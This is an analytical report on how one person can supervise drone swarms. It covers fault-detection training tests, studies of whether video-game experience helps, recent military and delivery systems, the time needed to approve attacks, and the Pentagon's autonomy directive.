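| Share of faults the operator normally catches | Chance of catching all 10 | Chance of catching all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 35% | 5% |
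| 99% | 90% | 75% |

In a test with ten faults, an operator who normally misses one in five would still catch them all about one time in nine. With 29 faults, even an operator who normally misses one in ten would rarely catch them all. But nobody would be surprised by the twenty-ninth fault, and spreading the faults over enough quiet shifts to keep them surprising could take months.

Instructors can test the course itself by giving each graduate one unannounced fault during an otherwise normal mission. If only 18 of 30 graduates catch the fault in time, the course needs work. Instructors would still need longer tests to judge whether an individual is ready to command real vehicles near the public.

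The instructors could use the same approach to measure how skills fade, testing a third of the graduates straight after the course, a third after one month without practice and a third after three months. Testing one group repeatedly would give a misleading answer, because each test is also practice. The instructors could then set the interval between refreshers by whichever skill fell below the required standard first.

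## Whether video-game experience helps

The US Army hopes that recruits who play video games already have some of the skills a drone course teaches, which could shorten their training. Action games often require players to follow several things on a screen, decide quickly which one matters most, and handle a controller much like the ones that fly small drones. However, most studies of gamers test how well they fly one drone, and few test how well they supervise several. Gamers have a large advantage when they first learn to fly but a smaller one in supervision, and in one long experiment in which little happened, they did worse than other people at part of the job.

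### Supervising several drones

In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) had 101 people supervise several simulated drones for an hour. Lin's doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (2017), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The participants were students, about 19 years old on average, who knew nothing about operating drones and received about an hour of training. Each supervised four drones with a mouse and keyboard, helped by software whose recommendations were right 80% of the time.

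Participants had two main tasks. In the easier one, they had 30 seconds to count the diamonds among about two dozen symbols on an aerial picture. In the harder one, they had 20 seconds to tell hostile tanks from friendly ones in a blurred picture and decide whether to authorise an attack. They also had side jobs, such as answering radio calls and clicking on warning lights.

The table shows how closely gaming experience matched performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

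| Participants' own account of their gaming | Accuracy at counting symbols | Accuracy at identifying tanks | Agreement with the software about tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at video games in general | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Skill at first-person shooters | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Skill at other action games | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Hours of games per week | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Gaming had no measurable connection with performance on the easier task and a modest one with performance on the harder task. The strongest correlation with accuracy, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy between people. Skilled action gamers also left fewer tank pictures unopened. Statistical tests found no evidence that gaming mattered more when participants had many side jobs, though Lin had expected it to.

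*The effect of video game experience and the ability to handle workload* examined whether gamers also cope better with a sudden increase in work. In a drone simulation, 21 people worked under low workload, high workload, a gradual rise and a sudden jump. Self-described gamers were more accurate overall. But Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues, describing this experiment in *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, report that it used up to 16 drones and that gamers and non-gamers did not differ during the changes in workload. With about ten people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed all but a very large difference.

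Two experiments on the same simulator suggest that gamers' advantage depends on how busy they are. In both, people worked with planning software to direct a group of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. Sessions in the first experiment lasted ten minutes, and the software suggested a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Cummings, Clare and Hart found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that people with gaming experience tended to work more closely with the software, and that people who worked more closely with it performed better.

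Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, used a slower, four-hour mission with one new target to find each hour. This appears to be the experiment on boredom described earlier. Thirty people had complete results, and those who played video games more than once a week counted as gamers. Gaming did not predict how well people found or tracked targets, but gamers scored about half a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 2, at destroying hostile ones. In Hart's statistical model, a gamer would have to spend about six percentage points more of the session interacting with the system to make up the difference, when the average was only 11%.

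Hart suggests that gamers are used to more stimulation than a long, quiet mission provides. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The mission had only two hostile targets. If gaming made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in 26, which is not very rare when a researcher examines three measures of performance.

### When gamers trust the software

According to Lin and colleagues, gamers trusted the automation more in demanding conditions. Most of the evidence for this in the dissertation is that gamers agreed with the software more often about the tanks. When participants rated their own trust, only two of the 18 correlations with gaming were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. The ratings were also not significantly related to how often people followed the software's advice.

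Participants could raise their scores by agreeing with the software more often. They averaged 76% on the tank pictures, while accepting every recommendation in time would have given them about 80%. Suppose the software's recommendations are right for 80 of 100 pictures. One operator accepts 64 of the right recommendations and rejects 11 of the 20 wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions. Another accepts 76 of the right ones but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones, making 81 correct decisions despite missing 15 of the software's mistakes instead of 9. Gamers' higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that they were better at catching errors.

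Which operator is better depends on how serious the errors are. If accepting a wrong recommendation means firing on a friendly tank, the operator who is more skeptical of the software is probably safer. The one who accepts its advice more readily gets more done when overloaded, if most mistakes are minor. When participants had many side tasks, their agreement with the software about tanks fell from 75% to 70%, and they left more pictures unopened. Lin considers this a failure to use a fairly reliable aid when people most needed it. Gamers' greater willingness to accept advice would help in that situation.

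Video-game experience can also stop operators from correcting the machines. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, researchers tried to give three groups of operators different levels of trust in planning software before a mission. Frequent gamers were more inclined than others to trust the software too much. Gamers whom the researchers had made more sceptical achieved 10% better system performance than gamers encouraged to trust it. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the sceptical gamers started with a level of trust closer to that of non-gamers and did more to correct their search teams.

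However, when Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) compared a reliable aid with an unreliable one in *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection*, skilled gamers relied less on the unreliable one than other people did. Perhaps gamers quickly recognise software that is often wrong but trust software too much when it is usually right. If so, they would need to take particular care with good swarm software, because it rarely makes mistakes.

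### Searching and flying

The results are more consistently positive for search and flying tasks. In one experiment, 49 people completed nine trials of a simulated search and rescue mission. Those who played more video games reported a lower workload and performed better on several measures.

In a Spanish experiment published in 2025, Ramallo-Luna and colleagues compared 22 gamers, who played at least five hours a week, with 29 people who played less or not at all. Participants received ten minutes of instruction and two minutes of free flight, then flew one simulated quadcopter through 24 exercises, including hovering, landing and flying in squares.

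*The Transferability of Pilots' Video Gaming Experience to the Skills* (2024) describes an experiment with 62 certified pilots who had never flown a drone. Half played action games for at least five hours a week, and the other half played games of any kind for less than an hour a week. Each flew one simulated drone around an obstacle course. The researchers froze the screen six times to ask questions such as how many waypoints remained and whether the next one was to the left or right.

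| Average result | Gamers | Non-gamers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the 24 exercises | 28 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Errors in the 24 exercises (sum of the five skill areas) | 15.7 | 63.5 |
| Workload in the 24 exercises (0 to 100) | 40 | 55 |
| Correct answers on the obstacle course (out of 6) | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Time to answer correctly on the obstacle course | 1.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Crashes on the obstacle course | 2.4 | 2.5 |

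These differences are large, except for the crashes. Based on the statistics for the Spanish experiment, a randomly chosen gamer would make fewer errors than a randomly chosen non-gamer about 89% of the time. On the obstacle course, the difference in correct answers was 0.93 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. More gamers than non-gamers also finished the course, although both groups crashed about as often.

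Knowing where the next waypoint is helps a person steer one drone, but keeping track of a swarm requires a different kind of situation awareness, such as knowing which six of sixty drones have lost their link. The obstacle course therefore doesn't show that gamers would be better at tracking a swarm.

Comparisons with trained pilots are less one-sided. In experiments from 2009 and 2011, McKinley and colleagues used a simulator of the Predator, a large military drone. According to Ramallo-Luna and colleagues, gamers did better than pilots at monitoring several targets, responding quickly and predicting where a moving object would go while it was out of sight. Pilots did better at handling several different tasks at once, and both groups landed the drone about equally well. A swarm commander also has to handle several different tasks at once, and so needs the skills of both groups.

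Researchers at the University of Liverpool also compared gamers with pilots, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?* Gamers with flight-simulator experience, private pilots, professional pilots and people with neither background each operated one simulated aircraft. In every phase from taxiing to landing, they made decisions involving different amounts of danger and could fly by hand or use the automation. Gamers scored better than private pilots, and almost as well as professionals, on a measure of personality, rather than flying skill, that is linked to staying calm under stress. Jacqueline Wheatcroft, who led the work with Mike Jump, said there was not enough research to be confident that gamers make good drone pilots.

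### Do games cause the advantage?

All of these experiments compared people who had already chosen whether to play. As Lin points out, people who are good at dividing their attention may be more likely to take up action games. They would do well at a drone station even if they had learned nothing from games.

The amount of play that counts as gaming experience also varies between experiments. A person who plays for an hour on three evenings a week would be a gamer in Hart's experiment, a non-gamer in the Spanish one, and ineligible for the obstacle-course experiment. Leaving out moderate players, as the obstacle-course experiment did, makes the difference between the groups look larger than it would be among ordinary applicants. In the earlier RESCHU experiment, even a little gaming experience was enough to show a benefit, which makes it doubtful that more play always helps.

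The people in these experiments reported their own gaming habits and sometimes rated their own skill. In the 101-person experiment, these skill ratings generally predicted performance better than hours of play did. Skill itself may explain this, but confident people may also rate themselves highly and worry less about an unfamiliar simulator. Skilled gamers reported less distress and worry before the session, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end.

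Familiarity with controllers could explain part of the advantage in flying, since participants used handheld controllers for both the quadcopter and the obstacle course. A drone instructor told Smithsonian magazine that gamers were typically much better at operating the cameras and other sensors on his school's aircraft, which use a PlayStation-style controller. He thought conventional pilots were better with larger drones. Familiarity with controllers can't explain the result for the tank pictures, because those participants used a mouse and keyboard.

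The type of game probably matters too. The Liverpool gamers had practised on flight simulators, which are very similar to the test, while most of the Spanish gamers played several types of game. Age could also explain the results of the Spanish experiment, whose participants varied more in age, but not those of the 101-person experiment, where nearly everyone was about the same age.

In the 101-person experiment, men averaged 80% on the tank pictures and women 73%, but men also had far more gaming experience. Once Lin accounted for gaming, gender no longer predicted accuracy or stress, whereas gaming still predicted performance after accounting for gender. Nearly all the gender differences in the search and rescue experiment disappeared in the same way. This suggests that differences in gaming experience explain much of the gap, though it doesn't prove that gaming itself improved performance.

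None of the ten women finished the obstacle course, compared with 42% of the men. Seven of the women were in the non-gaming group, so the higher completion rate among gamers may partly reflect gender or some other difference between the men and women.

An experiment on route planning tested whether video games help operators by improving their spatial skills. The results for people operating ground vehicles were consistent with this explanation. Among those operating drones, gamers had better spatial skills, but these skills did not significantly improve their performance.

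The best way to find out whether games cause the advantage is to assign people to play them. Lin cites work by Spence and Feng suggesting that training on video games improves performance at other spatial tasks, but supervising drones is a very different task. A useful experiment would take people who rarely play and give some 30 hours of an action game, some 30 hours in a drone simulator, and some no practice. All would then supervise a simulated swarm with planted faults. The simulator group is essential because an instructor with 30 hours to fill needs to know whether games are a better use of the time than the simulator.

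### Recruiting gamers

The US Army has begun asking recruits whether they were good video gamers and whether they build drones at home, Colonel Nicholas Ryan said, according to the drone news site DroneXL. He was speaking about the drone competition that brought more than 200 soldiers to Huntsville, Alabama, in February 2026. Most of the competitors who spoke to reporters said that gaming separated the best pilots from the good ones. Sergeant Cory Koehn, from the Army's drone team, said gamers learn to fly significantly faster.

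Their experience agrees with the Spanish results, but it concerns flying single drones. Gaming is also so common among young people that most good drone pilots would probably be gamers even if playing made no difference. The obstacle-course paper cites a figure that about two-thirds of Americans play for at least an hour a week. To find out whether the question is useful, the Army would also need to record how many of the recruits who struggled were gamers.

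Faster learning at the start may not save much training time. The Spanish gamers finished their exercises 29 minutes sooner. If that lead stayed the same, it would be about 1% of the 40 to 50 hours that soldiers at Fort Stewart spend in the simulator. If gamers continued to learn twice as fast, they would save more than 20 hours. The experiments tested people new to drones and did not follow them through a full course, so they can't show which estimate is closer. In the earlier comparison of hand movements and a remote controller, an early advantage in accuracy shrank with practice.

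Gaming experience is a weak signal for choosing swarm commanders. Suppose 100 people apply and the correlation between gaming skill and accuracy is 0.37, the highest in the 101-person experiment. If both follow a bell curve, about 31 of the 50 most accurate applicants would be in the top half for gaming skill. An organisation that rejected the bottom half would lose the other 19 or so.

It would also reject many more women than men. In the same experiment, a cut-off halfway between the men's and women's average skill at action games would have excluded roughly four in five women and just over one in five men. A similar cut-off for accuracy with the tank pictures would have excluded about three in five women and one in three men. A direct test measures the skill the organisation wants and gives people who have never played video games a chance to show it.

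An instructor can still use gaming experience to help decide where a recruit should start training. A recruit who plays often could skip some basic steering exercises after showing they can steer, and spend the time learning to recognise faults. Gamers may also benefit from seeing examples of the planning software's mistakes before their first mission, because the frequent gamers in the trust experiment performed better when they began with some scepticism.

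## What recent military and civil systems ask of one operator

Operators' jobs differ greatly between recent systems, which makes it harder to choose and train people for them. Some systems require the operator to approve every attack, while others let the operator mark an area or set a rule and leave the individual decisions to software. The difference matters little with three drones, because three approvals take about a minute, but with a hundred it can determine whether one person can do the job.

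### The Camp Blanding test

In January 2026, one operator at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida, attacked a column of inflatable tanks with drones carrying explosives. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that one of the four drones acted as a "leader", guiding the other three to their targets. Officials called it the first armed swarm attack on American soil.

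DefenseScoop dates the test to 8 January, while *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026) gives 13 January, which may be the day Auterion, the software company involved, announced it. The sources also differ on the number of drones, because Auterion mentions only the three that struck.

According to Auterion, the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, while software handled navigation, formation flying and guidance. When DefenseScoop asked a defence official whether the swarm used AI, the official did not specify.

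The operator therefore had about three attacks to authorise, on targets that nobody could mistake for civilians. Special operations troops, Marines, Air Force bomb-disposal personnel and several companies also took part. Neither account mentions jamming, a fault or an attack that the operator called off. The test is good evidence that one person can start a coordinated attack with a few drones, but it does not show whether that person could have stopped one.

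Lorenz Meier of Auterion said afterwards that the model of one pilot per drone was "obsolete". Nathan Ecelbarger, whose US National Drone Association helped run the demonstration, thought commanders might one day face swarms of hundreds, but called it "an open ended question".

### From three drones to two hundred

Ukrainian units use similar software in combat, also with small numbers of drones. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that they had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and at most with eight. Soldiers marked a target zone, and the drones coordinated with one another to decide when each would strike. A planner, a drone operator and a navigator did a job that would otherwise have needed nine people, although a typical team still had as many people as drones.

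Sine Engineering, which DefenseScoop lists among the companies at Camp Blanding, makes another Ukrainian system, Pasika. The company says the drones fly themselves to a waiting area, where one pilot takes control of them one at a time. If each attack took five minutes, the pilot could make at most twelve an hour, however many drones were waiting.

In January 2025, Sweden's armed forces and the defence company Saab announced swarm software that they said would let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once. Chinese state media say a system called Atlas can control up to 96 drones, and have claimed that one soldier can control 200. Both Chinese figures are unverified and give little information about what the person does after launch. One person can start a light show with thousands of drones, for example, because someone has planned every route beforehand.

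The British-led trial of 2026, in which soldiers launched up to six drones at a time, had more modest aims. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes two weeks of preparation near Copehill Down, on Salisbury Plain, then a week in which Britain, the United States and Australia took turns flying missions. The main achievement was a system that let the three countries' swarms share data immediately. Engineers worked alongside the soldiers, and the teams repeatedly checked the software's identifications to make it better at finding targets in woodland. An Irish Guards drone pilot called supplying it with pictures of battlefield objects "a mammoth task".

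In October 2026, DARPA tested four autonomous ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, an operator received a tip about a simulated enemy and satellite pictures, and sent the vehicles to investigate. One scouted ahead while the other three waited. They then moved up to cover it, the team fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away, and the last vehicle came over a ridge to assess the result. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve every shot.

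| System | Machines | Operator's decisions | Other people | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Blanding, US | 4 launched, 3 struck | Objectives and permission to attack | Troops and company staff | Live explosives, inflatable tanks | Official video, official and company statements |
| Swarmer, Ukraine | Usually 3, up to 8 | Target zone and permission to attack | Two others in the team | Combat | Press report |
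| Pasika, Ukraine | Several per pilot | Each attack | Unclear | Unclear | Company's description |
| Fort Knox, US | 4 ground vehicles | Where to go, and every shot | Technicians | Simulated enemy | DARPA's account |
| British-led trial | Up to 6 at a time | Search area and type of mission | Scientists and engineers | Woodland and rain | Military accounts without scores |
| Swedish swarm | Up to 100 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Announced capability |
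| Atlas, China | Up to 96 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | State media, unverified |
| One-soldier claim, China | 200 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | State media, unverified |

The clearest accounts of what the operator did come from systems with eight machines or fewer, and the largest figures have the least evidence to support them. OFFSET, with about a hundred vehicles, is the exception, but its swarm carried no weapons. In its next experiment, the British Army plans to mix real and virtual drones to make the swarm as large as one that might appear in combat. That would allow a proper test of one operator with a large swarm, but the result would be of little use unless the virtual drones failed as often as real ones.

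### The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

Most of these systems join a few vehicles chosen to work together. The Pentagon also wants software that lets one operator command whatever mix of vehicles a unit has. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (DIU, 2026). The software would turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for the machines.

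The challenge has rounds of increasing difficulty. Companies that fail a round drop out, and successful ones can move directly to contracts for equipping the forces. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted people to give orders in plain language, stating the intended effects, limits, timing and priorities. He also wanted the human to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

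On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced progress in its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reproduces the department's claim to be building capabilities that "cut operator workload". The announcement gives no number of vehicles per operator, and the department will publish the results only when the challenge ends. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* (2026), evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces workload and can work with different kinds of vehicle.

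A workload result would be hard to interpret without the numbers of vehicles and faults. The evaluators would need to test Donovan's requirement separately, with pauses for questions like those in FleetScape and some deliberately misunderstood orders. For armed vehicles, an entry that reduced workload by 15% and whose operators caught nearly all the mistakes would be a better choice than one that reduced it by 30% but whose operators caught half.

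### How many delivery drones one pilot may supervise

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how many drones a delivery company can assign to each pilot. Its rules for small drones, known as Part 107, allow a person to fly only one at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. The large delivery companies instead operate under air-carrier certificates, with their own exemptions and conditions, so the number of drones per pilot depends on the terms of each company's approval.

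In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the simpler of its two kinds of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 active aircraft. The limit applies to the company's fleet, not to each person supervising it, so a company with 100 aircraft and five people on duty would average 20 aircraft per person.

The European Union has no single ratio of drones to operators for deliveries either. Deliveries over towns generally need permission from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment that covers the aircraft, crew and procedures. Two authorities can therefore reach different decisions about similar operations.

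A good safety record supports assigning more aircraft to each pilot, but only if it covers the relevant events, such as two aircraft needing the same pilot at once. Suppose a company has made 20,000 flights without that happening. After n trials without an event, its rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which here is about one in 6,700 flights. At 1,000 flights a day, the event could still happen about once a week.

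Even this assumes that future flights resemble past ones. If the company made its 20,000 flights with five aircraft per pilot, they are poor evidence of how safely one pilot could manage twenty, because problems overlap more often as the number of aircraft grows. The record may also include few days when a storm forced the whole fleet to return at once. A regulator could ask the company to raise the number of aircraft per pilot in steps, and to show in a simulator how its pilots cope when several aircraft need help at the same time.

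A delivery pilot has an easier job than an operator who approves attacks. Nobody has to authorise each parcel drop, and a drone with a problem can often return or land by itself, so the pilot mainly handles exceptions. Not attacking is also a simple, safe alternative to an attack, but an enemy can exploit this by jamming the link that would carry the operator's permission.

### The time it takes to approve each attack

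If each of the 96 drones in the Atlas claim found a target during a mission, and one operator took 20 seconds to approve each attack, the operator would need 96 × 20 = 1,920 seconds, or 32 minutes, to approve them all.

| Attacks | Time for one operator | Operators needed to finish within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 minute | 1 |
| 6 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 96 | 32 minutes | 7 |
| 200 | 67 minutes | 14 |

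If the drones find all 96 targets at about the same time, the operator will take more than half an hour to reach a decision on the last one. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel almost 16 kilometres in that time, so a drone would have to follow it or someone would have to find it again. Drones like those in OFFSET would run out of power before the operator reached the end of the list.

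The delay is much less serious for targets that don't move. A planner can examine 96 bunkers over several hours before launch, then have another person check the list. During the mission, the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed, for example that no bus has stopped beside a bunker. Many drones in a swarm may also be scouts or decoys, which don't attack and so don't need the operator's permission to do so.

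Decisions soon become worthless when an operator has to rush them. One operator approving 96 attacks in five minutes would have about three seconds for each. The operator could press a button in that time, but could hardly examine a picture, compare it with a map and look for people nearby.

Another approach is to let attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them. Cummings and Mitchell tested a display that gave an operator of four drones 30 seconds to veto. If software proposed 96 attacks at once with the same time limit, an operator who needed 20 seconds per target could finish examining only one before the other 95 went ahead.

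### Approving a group, an area or a rule

The alternative is to approve more than one attack at a time. An operator might approve a group of targets, such as twelve armoured vehicles parked together, or an area within which, for the next half hour, the drones may attack anything the software identifies as an enemy vehicle. Or a commander might approve a rule before the mission begins, for example that drones may attack rocket launchers that have just fired, but nothing within 200 metres of a house.

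| What a person approves | Approvals during a 96-drone attack | What the person can check beforehand | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack | 96 | Every target | Any attack not yet approved |
| Groups of twelve | 8 | What each group is, and some of its members | A group, or one attack if the display shows a problem in time |
| An area and a time limit | 1 | The boundary and what is normally inside it | Everything, or the attacks in part of the area |
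| A rule | None, if approved before launch | The wording, and how the software applies it to old pictures | Everything, or any exceptions the software reports |

The table applies when the radio link works. If the link fails, the operator can't stop a drone after launch, whichever method the commander has chosen. A drone that needs approval for each attack has to hold fire, while one cleared to attack within an area or under a rule can keep attacking.

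Each step down the table requires fewer approvals because software does more of the identification, so the software's errors matter more. Suppose the software identifies 98% of targets correctly and its errors are independent. Among 96 targets, it would make about two mistakes on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. An operator who approved a whole area would not stop any of these mistakes in advance.

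An operator who approved each attack would probably stop some of the mistaken ones. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people using fairly reliable software accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations because of automation bias and ordinary errors. At that rate, the two mistakes would fall to fewer than one on average. The comparison is rough, because those people had up to a minute per decision and weren't choosing targets, but it suggests that imperfect individual approval can save lives.

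Approving groups falls somewhere in between, depending on how carefully the operator checks them. An operator who examined three of the twelve targets in each group would make 24 checks, which would take eight minutes instead of 32, but would have only a one in four chance of checking any particular wrong target. Choosing which targets to check by risk would be better, starting with those near houses and those the software found hardest to identify, as long as its confidence is a useful guide to its errors.

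Approving an area can be safer than approving a list of targets when the operator knows a lot about the area. At sea, for example, a patrol might have confirmed that no civilian ships are within 30 kilometres. In a town, a boundary on a map protects civilians much less, because they can enter after the operator approves it. The time limit then matters as much as the boundary, because the operator's information about who is inside goes out of date within minutes.

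### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on these choices is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This version took effect on 25 January 2023 and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define this as a number of drones per person, a minimum time per decision or approval for each attack.

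It is more specific about interfaces, which trained operators must be able to understand readily. One way to achieve this is to state clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The interface must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but designers could apply them to a swarm in very different ways. For example, a display that showed "94 of 96 drones normal" would provide feedback on status, but an operator might also need to know where the other two were.

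The directive also requires training, doctrine and procedures for each system, as well as realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It doesn't specify how many hours of training are required. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. A swarm whose links are jammed can't get that input, so it can only end the attack.

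How much review a weapon needs depends on who selects the target. The directive distinguishes three kinds of system, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse them.

| Kind of system | Who selects the target | Closest form of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or specific groups of targets | Each attack or each group |
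| Autonomous | The system selects and attacks targets after activation | An area or a rule |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system selects them, but an operator can step in and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs | An area or a rule, with a working means of stopping the attack |

The third definition comes closest to requiring that a person be able to correct the machines in time. Under this definition, an operator whose order reaches a drone after it has struck has not supervised the attack. To call a swarm operator-supervised, a developer would therefore need evidence of how quickly operators notice a wrong attack and whether their order to stop arrives soon enough.

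New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the forces can use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, but not people. These defensive systems are exempt partly because an operator may not have time to decide about each target. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator who needs 20 seconds for each can decide about only three.

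The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version does not prohibit any particular weapon system. The policy also doesn't require a "human in the loop", a phrase often taken to mean that a person approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted, when the 2012 version was in force, that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover a swarm that only searches, like OFFSET's.

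America's allies use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states supported in September 2025. None of these phrases makes clear whether approving an area is enough, although "meaningful" may sound stricter than "appropriate".

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The analysis also argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. In a swarm, a drone that only follows orders may seem fairly simple even though separate software has chosen its target, so reviewing the drone alone would miss the most important decision.

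Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rapid revision of the directive could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what the department would do if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a related dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and took coercive action against the company. If vendors give up such conditions, more will depend on the directive.

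### Whether approval in advance is real control

The best argument for commanding by rules is that people think better before an attack than during one. A commander can spend a day on a rule, discuss it with a lawyer and test it on thousands of old pictures to see what the drones would have attacked, which nobody can do in 20 seconds under fire. Armies already work largely this way. The British Army compares instructing a swarm to giving orders to a soldier, who also needs to know beforehand what is and isn't allowed. Agreeing on such rules between three countries was an important part of its trial.

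Critics say that approval in advance can become nominal, because the person formally responsible for an attack may never have judged it. Suppose a rule permits attacks on armoured vehicles, and the crew of one climbs out and raises a white flag. A soldier would probably understand at once that the order no longer made sense, but software might still correctly identify an armoured vehicle and attack it. The commander who approved the rule never considered this vehicle, and the operator may see the flag too late or not at all.

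Approval of each attack can also become a formality. An operator who has accepted all 500 proposals may have had excellent software or may have stopped checking, and the record alone can't show which. A supervisor could find out by planting wrong proposals, as in a test of training. To test a rule that permits attacks, the supervisor could show its author some of the cases it would allow, including surrendering crews and ambulances beside military vehicles, and ask which attacks the author would have refused.

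Advance approval is easiest to defend when the area is small, the time is short, the targets are distinctive and an operator can still stop the attack. Military pressures make several of these conditions harder to meet. Meier wants to shorten the time between a decision and its effect until the enemy can't react, but a faster attack also leaves the operator less time to notice a mistake. The British Army expects AI-powered swarms to help when an enemy jams the signals between drones and their pilots. Jamming can also block an order to call off the attack, so the drones need preset conditions for abandoning it on their own.
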